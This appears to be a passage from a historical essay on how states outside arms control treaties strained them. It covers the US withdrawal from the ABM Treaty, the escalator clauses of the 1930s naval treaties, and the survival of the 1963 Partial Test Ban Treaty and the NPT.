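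Clinton failed to persuade Putin at their June summit. In September, after interceptors had missed their targets in two of three tests, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. Strobe Talbott, Clinton's deputy secretary of state, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business* that Putin had hoped for better terms from the next president and ended up with no treaty.

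### The decision to withdraw

Bush took office promising to "move beyond" the treaty but had not decided what that meant. *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013) records a Heritage Foundation event at which officials who managed the withdrawal described the debate. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, wanted to stay in the treaty as long as possible and adjust it only when a test required it. John Rood, a White House official who favoured leaving, wrote a paper for the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, on the amendments that missile defence would need. He showed that the changes would reverse the treaty's meaning, replacing "prohibited" with "permitted" in one article after another. According to Rood, Rice never spoke of amending the treaty again.

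Rood's argument was sound for the programme Bush wanted, which included interceptors at sea and possibly in space. It did not rule out the smaller defence in Clinton's draft, which would have left the treaty's other limits in force. But Bush was not interested in a defence that small, and Russia had already rejected it.

Powell also persuaded his colleagues to brief General Yuri Baluyevsky, deputy chief of the Russian General Staff, on the planned American missile defence work, to see whether Russia would consider it legal. Baluyevsky replied that it would clearly violate the treaty. In November 2001 Rice told reporters that the United States would have to escape the treaty's constraints "one way or another", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice* (2001). The administration also asked Russia to leave the treaty with it, but Russia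 declined.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the notice that Washington sent to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine on 13 December. The notice cites as extraordinary events the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the fact that "a number of states are developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ballistic missiles". It names none of those states and does not accuse Russia of any violation. When Bush announced the withdrawal, he spoke of "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". He also invoked the attacks of 11 September, although no missile defence would have stopped the hijacked airliners.

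### Did the smaller states end the treaty?

The campaign against the treaty was much older than the threat that Bush cited. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official under Bush, traced it to the Reagan administration, when the enemy was the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation published a missile defence plan in the early 1980s and recommended overturning the treaty in 1995, three years before the North Korean launch. Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who had both served on the 1998 commission, were running the Pentagon by 2001. North Korea gave people who already wanted to leave the treaty a better argument than the Soviet threat, which they could no longer cite after the Cold War ended.

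The Clinton administration also took the missile threat from smaller states seriously, so the threat was not only a pretext. Clinton repeatedly called the treaty the cornerstone of strategic stability, yet he proposed changing its central rule because of North Korea and Iran. Republicans in Congress were pressing him to build a defence, so his proposal is imperfect evidence of what he believed. Still, it suggests that smaller states would have strained the treaty whoever won the 2000 election. The long-standing hostility of Bush's advisers to the treaty better explains why the United States withdrew.

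The American military did not lead the campaign to leave the ABM Treaty. Robert Joseph, who planned the withdrawal at the White House, complained that the uniformed services, up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had come to accept vulnerability to missiles, perhaps because defences would compete for their budgets. Because Joseph opposed the treaty, his complaint is good evidence that the officers were not asking to leave it. Yet the treaty's limit on defences was a real obstacle to defending the country. Clinton's negotiators had admitted to Moscow that even their small system "contravenes" the treaty, in the words of the Federation of American Scientists' *NMD Protocol*. The INF Treaty allowed the United States to put its missiles on ships, but the ABM Treaty banned sea-based defences too, leaving only retaliation and diplomacy to deal with a long-range missile.

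The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without alleging a Russian breach, so Russian cheating cannot explain the decision. This answers the question that is usually hardest, whether the United States would have stayed if its partner had complied. The remaining explanations are the missile programmes of smaller states and the older wish to build defences, which were hard to separate because each strengthened the case for the other.

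### Whether the forecast was right

In 2003 Thielmann called the commission's warning a false alarm. None of the countries it named had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental missile, and North Korea had suspended its long-range tests. But the five-year estimate was hard to disprove, because the five years began when a country decided to acquire such a missile, and the United States might not detect that decision. If no missile appeared, the commission's defenders could say that the country had not yet decided to acquire one.

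North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017. That November it tested one with enough range to reach all of the continental United States. The treaty's opponents were therefore right about the most important of the three countries, although the missiles came 19 years after the report. Iraq never built such a missile, and Iran had not tested one by 2018.

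This late success does not show that the United States had to leave the treaty in 2001. The United States installed its first interceptor in Alaska in July 2004, about two years and seven months after giving notice. At the same pace, a government that waited until North Korea's first nuclear test would have had interceptors installed by mid-2009, eight years before North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile. Supporters of withdrawal can reply that nobody knew in 2001 how much time there was, and that the interceptors needed years of further testing after installation. These are strong points, but they justify withdrawal with a forecast, and any government could justify leaving almost any treaty that way.

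### Why such weak states mattered

In 1999 American intelligence agencies judged the Russian missile threat to be "orders of magnitude" greater than that from North Korea, Iran or Iraq. The treaty came under pressure at a time when Russia was retiring so many warheads that the agencies expected the total number that could hit the United States to fall by thousands by 2015.

The smaller states could have this effect because American planners thought a single nuclear missile was enough to make a defence worth having if retaliation might not deter the leader who controlled it. The treaty banned any defence of the whole United States, however small. The planners were not comparing arsenals, whereas in the worked example at the start a non-party becomes a problem only when it has half as many weapons as a party. A non-party could also have this effect without building the systems the treaty limited.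 North Korea had no missile defences, but its offensive missiles made American defences more valuable.

A weak state outside a treaty can disturb it more easily if the treaty bans a capability outright than if it sets a high ceiling. New START allowed 1,550 deployed warheads, so a few North Korean missiles hardly affected it. An escalator clause might have helped the ABM Treaty by allowing a fixed number of interceptors for each intercontinental missile that a non-party tested. But Russia would have had to trust the United States to stop at that number.

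Defences built against weak states also affected stronger ones. China then had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, roughly the number of warheads that Clinton's first 100 interceptors were supposed to stop. It still cites American defences when it refuses nuclear limits. Russia's reaction was mild at first. Putin said on the day of the notice that the withdrawal did not threaten Russian security, and in 2002 he and Bush agreed to cut deployed strategic warheads by about two-thirds. But by 2007 he was threatening to leave the INF Treaty, as Washington planned to put interceptors in Poland. Bush told him that year that he "didn't realize the harshness of your reaction", according to transcripts that the National Security Archive (2025) obtained through a lawsuit.

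## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and their clauses on outside shipbuilding

Unlike the ABM Treaty, the naval treaties of the 1930s had escalator clauses, which let a worried party build beyond the limits without leaving the treaty. These treaties had three or more main parties, so they are an imperfect match for a two-power bargain. They are still the best evidence of how escalator clauses work, because governments invoked the clauses several times between 1936 and 1938.

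### The Washington ratios and the 1930 clause

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3, and to 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. If circumstances changed, a worried party could only call a conference and seek an amendment "by mutual agreement", according to the copy of the treaty in the National Library of New Zealand.

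The Washington treaty did not cap the total tonnage of smaller warships, so the navies competed in those instead. The publisher of *Warships After London*, by the naval historian John Jordan, says the treaty stopped new battleships for a decade but shifted attention to large cruisers.

The London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930 also capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for the three countries that accepted Part III. The ceilings add up to 526,200 tons for the United States, 541,700 for the British Commonwealth and 367,050 for Japan. France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of Part III. Italy wanted the right to a fleet as large as France's, and France would not agree to this without a promise of help if it were attacked.

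The absence of France and Italy worried Britain most. Their warships were close to British home waters and to the Mediterranean route to India, while the American and Japanese fleets were mostly an ocean away. Britain had already reduced its stated requirement from 70 cruisers to 50. If France and Italy raced each other to build warships, the ceiling Britain had agreed with the United States and Japan could leave it short of ships in Europe.

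Article 21, as set out in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a party exceed its tonnage limits if it believed that new construction by a power outside Part III had "materially affected" its security. The party had to tell the other two how much tonnage it would add, in which categories and why, and could then go ahead. The other two could make a proportionate increase in the same categories. All three had to consult, but none had a veto, and the treaty did not say how much an outsider had to build before the clause applied.

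The right to a proportionate increase protected the ratios, but it also meant that an outsider's shipbuilding could lead to increases even by parties it didn't threaten. If Britain added 10% to its destroyers because of France, Japan could add 10% too, although French destroyers were no danger to Japan. American officials disagreed about what "proportionate" meant. The navy secretary, Charles Adams, thought that the United States could answer extra British light cruisers with heavy ones, which had bigger guns. Admiral William Pratt disagreed, and nobody settled the point.

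### How the parties used the clause in 1936

Germany did the most to bring the clause into use, more than France or Italy. In June 1935 Britain agreed to a German fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage, with a higher share for submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having. Britain soon cited German naval growth as a danger, though it had agreed to some of that growth.

In May 1936 Britain asked the United States and Japan to let it keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its ceiling of 150,000. Destroyers hunted submarines, and Japanese officials attributed the request to submarine building in Europe, according to Papers Past's *JAPANESE CAUTIOUS*. Neither government was keen to discuss the proposal, so Britain invoked Article 21 on 15 July. By early September the United States had announced, "very reluctantly", that it would keep 40,000 extra tons of destroyers,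 and Japan had said it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines. The New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936) pointed out that these decisions did not conflict with the treaty, since they all arose from Article 21.

Japan's submarines raised a legal problem. Britain had named only destroyers when it invoked the clause, so Japan could claim a proportionate increase only in destroyers, of about 28,000 tons. But Japan wanted to keep 15,598 tons of old submarines, which would put it 30% above its submarine ceiling. Washington suggested that Japan invoke the clause itself, and in December Japan agreed. It cited the needs of national defence "in the present international situation" but did not name any outside power whose shipbuilding threatened it. The American reply, attached to the State Department's *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, accepted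 Japan as the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines. The condition about outside shipbuilding had become a formality in the clause's first year of use.

*BRITISH AND JAPANESE NAVAL POLICY* (The Press, 1936) reported that Britain and Japan gave formal notice on 28 December, Britain for five light cruisers and Japan for the submarines. The treaty expired three days later. Its tonnage ceilings applied in full only on that last day, so the clause mainly let the two countries keep old ships they would otherwise have had to scrap just before the limits ended. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* reports that Robert Craigie, a British diplomat, did not find the Japanese submarines very alarming. The episode did little harm, and it shows that Japan still followed the legal procedures of a treaty it had already decided not to renew.

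### Japan's departure and the treaty of 1936

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. It wanted a "common upper limit", which would allow it a fleet as large as that of the United States or Britain. When the other powers refused, it walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, told the Senate that equal fleets would make Japan superior because the countries' needs and vulnerability differed (Davis (1936), *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*). The United States and Britain had to spread their ships over several oceans, while Japan could keep its fleet in the western Pacific.

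The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. Italy helped to negotiate it but would not sign while Britain and France were imposing sanctions on it over its invasion of Ethiopia. The treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage and restricted only the size and guns of each ship. It also required each party to announce its building programme every year and to give details of each ship at least four months before starting to build it.

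Japan had a reasonable objection to these terms. A limit on the size of each ship, with no limit on numbers, favours countries that can afford more ships, and Japan could not hope to outbuild the United States. Its best chance of competing was to build larger and better ships, which the new treaty would have ruled out.

The drafters knew that Japan might build such ships and included several ways to respond, which appear in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The table compares these responses with the earlier clauses.

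| Clause | What triggers it | What a party may do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922, Article XXI | Any change of circumstances that affects a party's security | Call a conference to amend the treaty | Until all agree |
| 1930, Article 21 | New construction by a power outside Part III | Add tonnage, which the others may match in proportion | None after notice |
| 1936, Article 4 | A Washington power has not accepted 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 | Use 16-inch guns | None |
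| 1936, Article 6 | Cruiser building by any power | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons | The usual four months for new ships |
| 1936, Article 25 | A non-party authorises, builds or buys a ship that breaks the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns as far as its security requires | Three months |
| 1936, Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances | Depart from its building programme for that year | Three months |

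A separate article let a party suspend its obligations in wartime. The Labour politician A. V. Alexander told Parliament in July 1937 that with so many exits the treaty was "mostly paper". He argued that Article 26 would let a determined government do whatever it liked (Hansard's *HC Deb 20 July 1937 vol 326 cc2001-53* (1937)). That overstates Article 26, which freed a party from its own annual programme but not from the limits on size and guns. But the treaty did not limit the number of battleships, so a government could start a naval race without using any of these clauses.

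### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

By January 1937 Britain could tell Japan that every other major naval power had agreed to a 14-inch limit on guns, except for two Soviet ships. But under Article 4 of the treaty, the limit would rise for everyone if Japan withheld its agreement, whether or not it built anything.

Britain asked Japan to accept the smaller guns and to avoid any action that would lead others to invoke the escalator clause, which might "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to Hull, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. The threat of escalation had no visible effect on Japan, which replied that it opposed limiting the quality of ships without limiting their quantity, and on 27 March formally refused. The deadline passed on 1 April, and the maximum gun calibre became 16 inches.

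The United States made one more appeal in June. On 10 July it announced that its two new battleships would carry 16-inch guns. The Poverty Bay Herald's *MOUNTING BIG GUNS* (1937) reported a belief in Washington that Japan did not intend to use larger guns and was refusing only because it wanted naval equality. In fact, Japan was preparing to build battleships with 18.1-inch guns.

Britain was the main loser. It had ordered its first two new battleships in July 1936, eight months before Japan's refusal, and had designed them for the 14-inch limit that it hoped others would accept. All five ships of that class were built with 14-inch guns. The Americans, who started later, had designed their ships to allow a switch to the larger gun. Under an automatic clause, a party knows what its rights will be if an outsider refuses to cooperate. But ships take years to design and build, so a party that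 starts early may have to commit itself before it knows which limit will apply.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about reports that it was building ships larger than the 1936 treaty allowed. One British member of Parliament had heard a figure of 43,000 tons. Britain wrote in its note that it would have to assume the reports were true if Japan did not reply satisfactorily by 20 February (Manawatu Standard's *TEXT OF NOTES* (1938)).

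Japan refused on 12 February to give any information. It argued that it had not signed the treaty, that a smaller naval power could not safely disclose its plans, and that its silence proved nothing (Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*).

Japan was right about the last point, which caused difficulty in Washington. Article 25 applied only if an oversized ship existed, and nobody could prove that one did. Davis doubted that the United States could certify it and preferred Article 26, while the US Navy wanted to act alone under Article 25, according to Moffat, *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*. Secretary of State Cordell Hull admitted to the embassy in London that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. The telegram, Hull (1938), *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, bears a note of President Roosevelt's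 approval. Hull later proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal left no choice but to accept the reports. The United States and Britain gave notice under Article 25 at the end of March.

The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun the battleship Yamato in November 1937 and started a sister ship in March 1938. Each would displace about 63,000 tons, far more than the reports suggested. Japan was already building both ships when Japanese naval circles said in April that American escalation might compel it to build bigger ones.

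During the three months of consultation that the treaty required, the United States wanted no upper limit on battleship size. Britain wanted a low limit because larger battleships cost more and it needed many of them. France did not intend to exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did. In May the United States offered 45,000 tons as the lowest limit it could accept, and Hull explained that it had agreed to set a limit largely because of the British arguments (Hull, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

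The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the maximum gun calibre at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted and that Britain would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938)). Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day, the Soviet Union followed in July, and Italy acceded in December. The Japanese ships that had prompted the increase were still about 18,000 tons over the new limit.

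### States that never joined and a party that left

France and Italy never accepted the 1930 limits on smaller warships, while Japan accepted them and then left. This difference affected what the remaining parties could do, because a state that has never joined may simply want better terms. Britain had some success in offering them. Separate agreements in July 1937 brought Germany and the Soviet Union under most of the 1936 rules, and the Soviet agreement permitted up to seven cruisers with larger guns than the treaty allowed. Italy objected to sanctions rather than to the limits, and it joined once relations improved.

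After 14 years under the limits, Japan had concluded that the ratio itself was unfair. It had already rejected everything the other powers could offer except equality, which they were determined to refuse.

Japan's departure also deprived the other powers of information. Under the earlier treaties Japan had reported each new warship, but by June 1937 Britain and Japan were no longer exchanging any shipbuilding information (Hansard's *HC Deb 02 June 1937 vol 324 cc997-8* (1937)). The Soviet Union was willing to report, but because Japan would disclose nothing, it won an exemption for the ships that it built and kept in the Far East.

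China never joined, so it resembles France and Italy in 1930 more than Japan in 1936. It might therefore be more willing than Japan was to accept unequal ceilings or special exemptions, though it could also come to see any lower ceiling as an insult.

### Whether the clauses worked

The 1938 increase is the clearest case so far of a non-party undermining a limit. Japan began building its oversized ships before the parties decided to raise the limit, the US Navy wanted the freedom to build larger ships, and no one was accusing a treaty partner of cheating. The United States would probably have kept to 35,000 tons if Japan had.

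The clauses helped the remaining parties. Without Article 25, the United States would probably have left the treaty or broken it. Instead it gave notice, waited three months and accepted a ceiling it had not wanted, and the parties kept their duty to report new ships. Davis had predicted that a flexible treaty might outlast the rigid Washington one. Japan's ships alone did not end the treaty, but it failed to outlast the Washington treaty because war broke out in Europe in September 1939, just over two years after it took effect.

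However, the legal framework was less valuable than it looked. Britain, France and the United States were unlikely to fight each other, so reassurance among them mattered little. Germany was the member they had most reason to fear, and it was cheating. Its battleship Bismarck, begun in 1936, displaced about 41,000 tons when the limit was 35,000. The parties adopted the 1938 protocol because of Japan, but it happened to raise the limit enough to allow a ship of that size.

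The clauses led treaty members to match some of the outsiders' growth, but they account for only a small part of the naval race. By Alexander's figures, the six largest naval powers raised their spending from £191 million to £354 million in the three years to 1937, before anyone invoked Article 25. Britain's share stayed at just under 30%, so it spent almost twice as much for about the same relative position. Alexander argued that limits on total tonnage had held spending down, and the 1936 treaty had none. He had a reason to praise the 1930 treaty, since he was navy minister when Britain signed it, but his explanation is plausible.

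Histories of the period disagree about whether even the stricter treaties were wise. The U.S. Senate's *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, a wartime account, argues that the Washington treaty gave the United States a false sense of security, which led it to neglect what had been the world's largest navy. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the World Wars, 1919-1939* gives more weight to the savings, which President Hoover put at $1 billion for the United States. It also reports that the 1930 limits outraged naval officers in all three countries, who each thought their own side had conceded too much. The Senate account blames the treaty for some of Congress's own choices, since for years the United States did not build all the ships it was allowed. An escalator clause, which let a country exceed its limits, could not have helped while the United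 States was still below them.

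## Why the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty outlasted states that stayed out

The naval powers of the 1930s needed escalator clauses because their limits put them at a disadvantage once outsiders built bigger ships. Two nuclear agreements of the 1960s have lasted far longer without such clauses. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated in Moscow in July 1963, is still in force, although France and China tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is also still in force, although four states outside it now have nuclear weapons.

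### The Chinese test that was supposed to end the ban

President Kennedy did not expect the test ban to survive a Chinese bomb. In January 1963 he told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks was to "halt or delay" China's nuclear programme, according to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). A month earlier his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had told Japan's foreign minister that a Chinese test would destroy a test ban treaty. In June Kennedy told the British prime minister that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested.

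Kennedy hoped for Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union had begun withdrawing its assistance to the programme in 1959, and relations between the two governments were getting worse. In May 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a private exchange of views on the programme. Dobrynin would talk only about the multilateral force, an American plan to give West Germany and other allies a role in a NATO fleet of nuclear missiles. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He would not isolate China while France was also rejecting the ban, and he thought nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

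Washington then considered other options, including air strikes and commando raids from Taiwan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already advised that overt force was unrealistic, though they thought Soviet cooperation might lead to a quick Chinese surrender instead of escalation. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided to let the test go ahead but to keep sounding out Moscow about joint action. Bundy raised the matter with Dobrynin again on 25 September. Burr and Richelson report that the ambassador assumed China would have a bomb and said it had "no importance" against either the Soviet Union or the United States.

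China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. Seven weeks earlier, American intelligence had judged that China would not test one before the end of the year. Analysts misjudged the timing because they were looking for plutonium, while China had used enriched uranium.

Neither Washington nor Moscow resumed testing in the atmosphere, although China tested there until 1980. France, which was testing underground in Algeria when the others signed the treaty, moved to the Pacific and tested in the atmosphere from 1966 to 1974. The negotiators had written the withdrawal clause with these two countries in mind, but no party has used it.

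### Why the parties kept the test ban

The 1963 treaty allowed underground testing. After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 1,100 underground tests between them, while France and China carried out about 70 in the atmosphere. Weapon designers can learn most of what they need from underground tests, so being free to test in the atmosphere gave France and China little advantage over the treaty's parties.

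Underground tests could not fully replace atmospheric ones. Very large bombs are hard to test underground, and only a high-altitude explosion shows directly how a nuclear blast affects radars and incoming warheads. The Joint Chiefs opposed a test ban for much of 1963, then accepted this one in August on several conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests and readiness to resume atmospheric testing. Their position suggests that the American military could tolerate the ban because it still allowed underground tests. A ban on all tests would have been much harder to keep while France and China were still testing, and the nuclear powers did not agree on one until 1996.

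Leaving the test ban would also have done nothing about China, because American tests in the atmosphere would not have slowed the Chinese nuclear programme. Some officials later wanted to leave the INF Treaty because American missiles in Asia could at least have threatened Chinese targets.

Officials had also become less alarmed about China. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could strike China, which could not strike back at American territory. According to the National Security Archive, the department judged in a study that October that the bomb's military value to China would be as a deterrent against attack. Bundy thought such analysis played down the political consequences. But even a government that shared his view had no reason to think that more atmospheric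 testing would help.

### How China's bomb led to a wider treaty

China's nuclear test had its largest effect on American policy towards allies. Scheinman (2021) writes that it led the Johnson administration to turn from talks on sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies to talks on a global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had its own reason to agree, because such a treaty would keep West Germany and Japan from getting the bomb.

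With the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two powers took up a proposal that other states, beginning with Ireland, had been making since the 1950s (Gibbons 2021). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear facilities, while states with nuclear weapons promise not to help others get them. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits members to negotiate towards disarmament.

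The Non-Proliferation Treaty was helped a great deal by its definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which covers any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That included France and China as well as the three original sponsors, so France and China could join later without giving up any warheads. Both did so in 1992. When the United States and Russia appealed in 2007 for other countries to join the INF Treaty, they offered China no similar terms.

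No one can know how many more countries would have built the bomb without the treaty, but officials at the time feared there would be many. According to *The Nuclear Club*, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, asked a class of military officers in May 1968 how long it would be until "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" had the bomb. Of those four countries, only India built one.

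### How the two rivals restrained other states

South Korea shows how several kinds of pressure worked together. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes how the Nixon administration's plan to reduce American forces abroad alarmed President Park Chung-hee, who began to seek the means to build a bomb. He approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. In the mid-1970s the United States got France to agree to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the United States threatened to cut off funding for the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade.

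Threats worked partly because Washington also offered security guarantees, which gave allies some of the protection they might have sought from bombs of their own. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, note that these guarantees required the protector to have more nuclear weapons, which was hard to reconcile with the promise to disarm. The guarantees are also hard to separate from the American troops who made them believable. Park first became alarmed over a plan to withdraw troops, even though the formal alliance remained.

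Help with civil nuclear power rewarded states for accepting inspections, but the reward was smaller than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's language implied. The historian Dane Swango, whose work Gavin and colleagues discuss, finds that the United States largely continued its pre-treaty assistance policy. Civil help could also be dangerous. India bargained with rival suppliers for years, using Soviet offers to get better terms from the Americans and French offers to interest the British. It then made the plutonium for its May 1974 nuclear test with a Canadian reactor and reprocessing technology of American origin.

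After that test the United States and the Soviet Union organised the main exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the nuclear counterpart of today's export controls on advanced AI chips. France and West Germany joined only under American and Soviet pressure. Guidelines adopted in January 1976 discouraged members from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries without them. Those plants make the material for bombs, so restricting them let suppliers keep selling ordinary reactors under inspection.

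Gheorghe counts ten states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2014. The table uses the same periods she does and adds the average time between new nuclear states.

| Period | New nuclear states | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 7 | About 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | 1 | 24 years |

The spread of nuclear weapons did slow, but the first slowdown was smaller than it looks. The seven early cases include the United States and the Soviet Union, whose own programs no joint policy between them could have stopped. Without those two, the early interval between new nuclear states is six years, not much shorter than the eight that followed. However, many more countries had the money and engineers for a bomb in 1985 than in 1955, so even a steady pace would have suggested restraint. The slowdown after 1991 is clearer, and South Africa also dismantled its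 arsenal in that period, which left nine nuclear states.

### The argument that the regime was collusion

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the two common explanations of the NPT are each partly right. The first is that the treaty is a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The second is that it is a cartel the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Their mathematical model combines the two. In it, most states would rather go without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours do too, but a few want them regardless, and someone has to stop those few.

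Suppose thirty states could build a bomb, but the superpowers can coerce only five. If twenty-five will abstain provided their neighbours do, the superpowers need to coerce only the other five. But if two or three of those five build a bomb anyway, their neighbours will change their minds, and soon there will be more states to coerce than the superpowers can manage. Voluntary compliance leaves few enough states for the superpowers to coerce, and coercing them makes it safe for the others to comply.

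A nonproliferation regime needs both superpowers, because otherwise one could restrain its allies while the other armed its own. Coe and Vaynman think that each saw advantages in letting chosen clients have the bomb until France became a difficult ally for Washington and China a hostile one for Moscow. They call the superpowers' cooperation collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden. Their evidence comes from records of the treaty negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found.

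The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), disputes that account of the superpowers' motive. He thinks they came together because each could now destroy the other and both wanted to stabilise Europe. Moscow's main worry was West Germany. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat who called the treaty "directed against" that country and said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China.

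This is a strong objection to the idea that the superpowers opposed every new nuclear state. It weakens the claim that they worked together less, since the Soviet Union helped set up the supplier controls the following year. It also explains why Khrushchev had refused to act against China in 1963. The two powers cooperated when both feared the same newcomer or when they had to give up little to do so, and Moscow would not coerce another communist state for Washington's benefit.

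Other critics question the argument's timing and scope. Elisabeth Roehrlich, in the same forum, asks how it fits with earlier superpower cooperation, such as the creation in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, and the 1963 test ban. Gheorghe dates effective cooperation to the mid-1970s, later than Coe and Vaynman do, and considers the supplier group more important than the treaty. Julia Macdonald points out that the model includes only two superpowers and leaves open whether a rising power such as China would help enforce the rules.

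### Why four nuclear outsiders did not bring the treaty down

Israel had nuclear weapons by about the end of the 1960s, though it has never said so. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested in 1998. None of the three has joined the NPT. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested three years later. SIPRI estimates that the four had about 490 warheads in January 2025, equal to roughly 6% of the combined American and Russian stockpiles.

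The NPT does not cap the arsenals of the states that lead it. When India exploded its bomb, the United States and the Soviet Union were still free under the treaty to build more warheads. A non-party's growing arsenal therefore never pushed them to choose between keeping a limit and building more, the choice that China's arsenal posed under New START. Leaving the NPT would have given them only the right to help other states get nuclear weapons, which neither wanted to do.

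The pressure fell instead on neighbours without the bomb. Pakistan was India's most worried neighbour, but it had never joined the treaty, so its response did not violate it. Japan and South Korea were members, and both faced a nuclear-armed China and later a nuclear-armed North Korea. They relied on American protection instead of their own weapons, and leaving the treaty would have put that protection at risk.

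Secrecy also helped, because a hidden arsenal puts less public pressure on neighbours to respond. The United States tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building weapons and, when it failed, persuaded them not to test or announce the weapons, according to research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller that Maddux and Macdonald review. But the same cases show how far Washington would compromise. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being" after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

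Such exceptions can still do harm slowly. Using data on violations of the nuclear rules, Kaplow (2014) finds that an institution's record of compliance affects how well states comply later. A regime can survive poor compliance, but each visible violation gives other members a reason to doubt that their restraint will be matched. In 1995, when three of the four outsiders already had nuclear weapons, the members extended the NPT indefinitely, so their doubts were not yet strong enough to make them abandon it.

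These two treaties suggest that a limit lasts longer if the parties have a good permitted substitute, or if they can work together to hold newcomers back. The parties to the test ban had a substitute but could not work together to hold China back, since every attempt to recruit Moscow against it failed. The NPT's parties could work together against newcomers, and American allies also had a substitute. The quality of the substitute matters, as the dispute over the INF Treaty's permitted sea- and air-launched missiles showed.

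Joint control also lasts only as long as the powers want it. The Quincy Institute says that Russia and China once supported sanctions against the spread of nuclear weapons but now obstruct them. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect that the United States will have to "pay more" for agreements with states that might build the bomb, as the sources of American influence decline. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that new suppliers are replacing the governments and companies that wrote the rules for nuclear trade. The NPT has outlasted the Cold War, but it has never operated for long with three large nuclear powers at odds with one another.

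### The charge of unfairness

The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that every other member must renounce. India refused to join, and had already objected to international inspections as a way for states with nuclear technology to hold down those without it. Many members were unhappy too, and at the first review conference, in 1975, non-nuclear states harshly criticised the lack of progress on disarmament. China was still outside the treaty, and that September its vice-premier, Ji Dengkui, told a Romanian official that Washington regarded treaties as pieces of paper it could tear up at any time, according to Gavin and colleagues.

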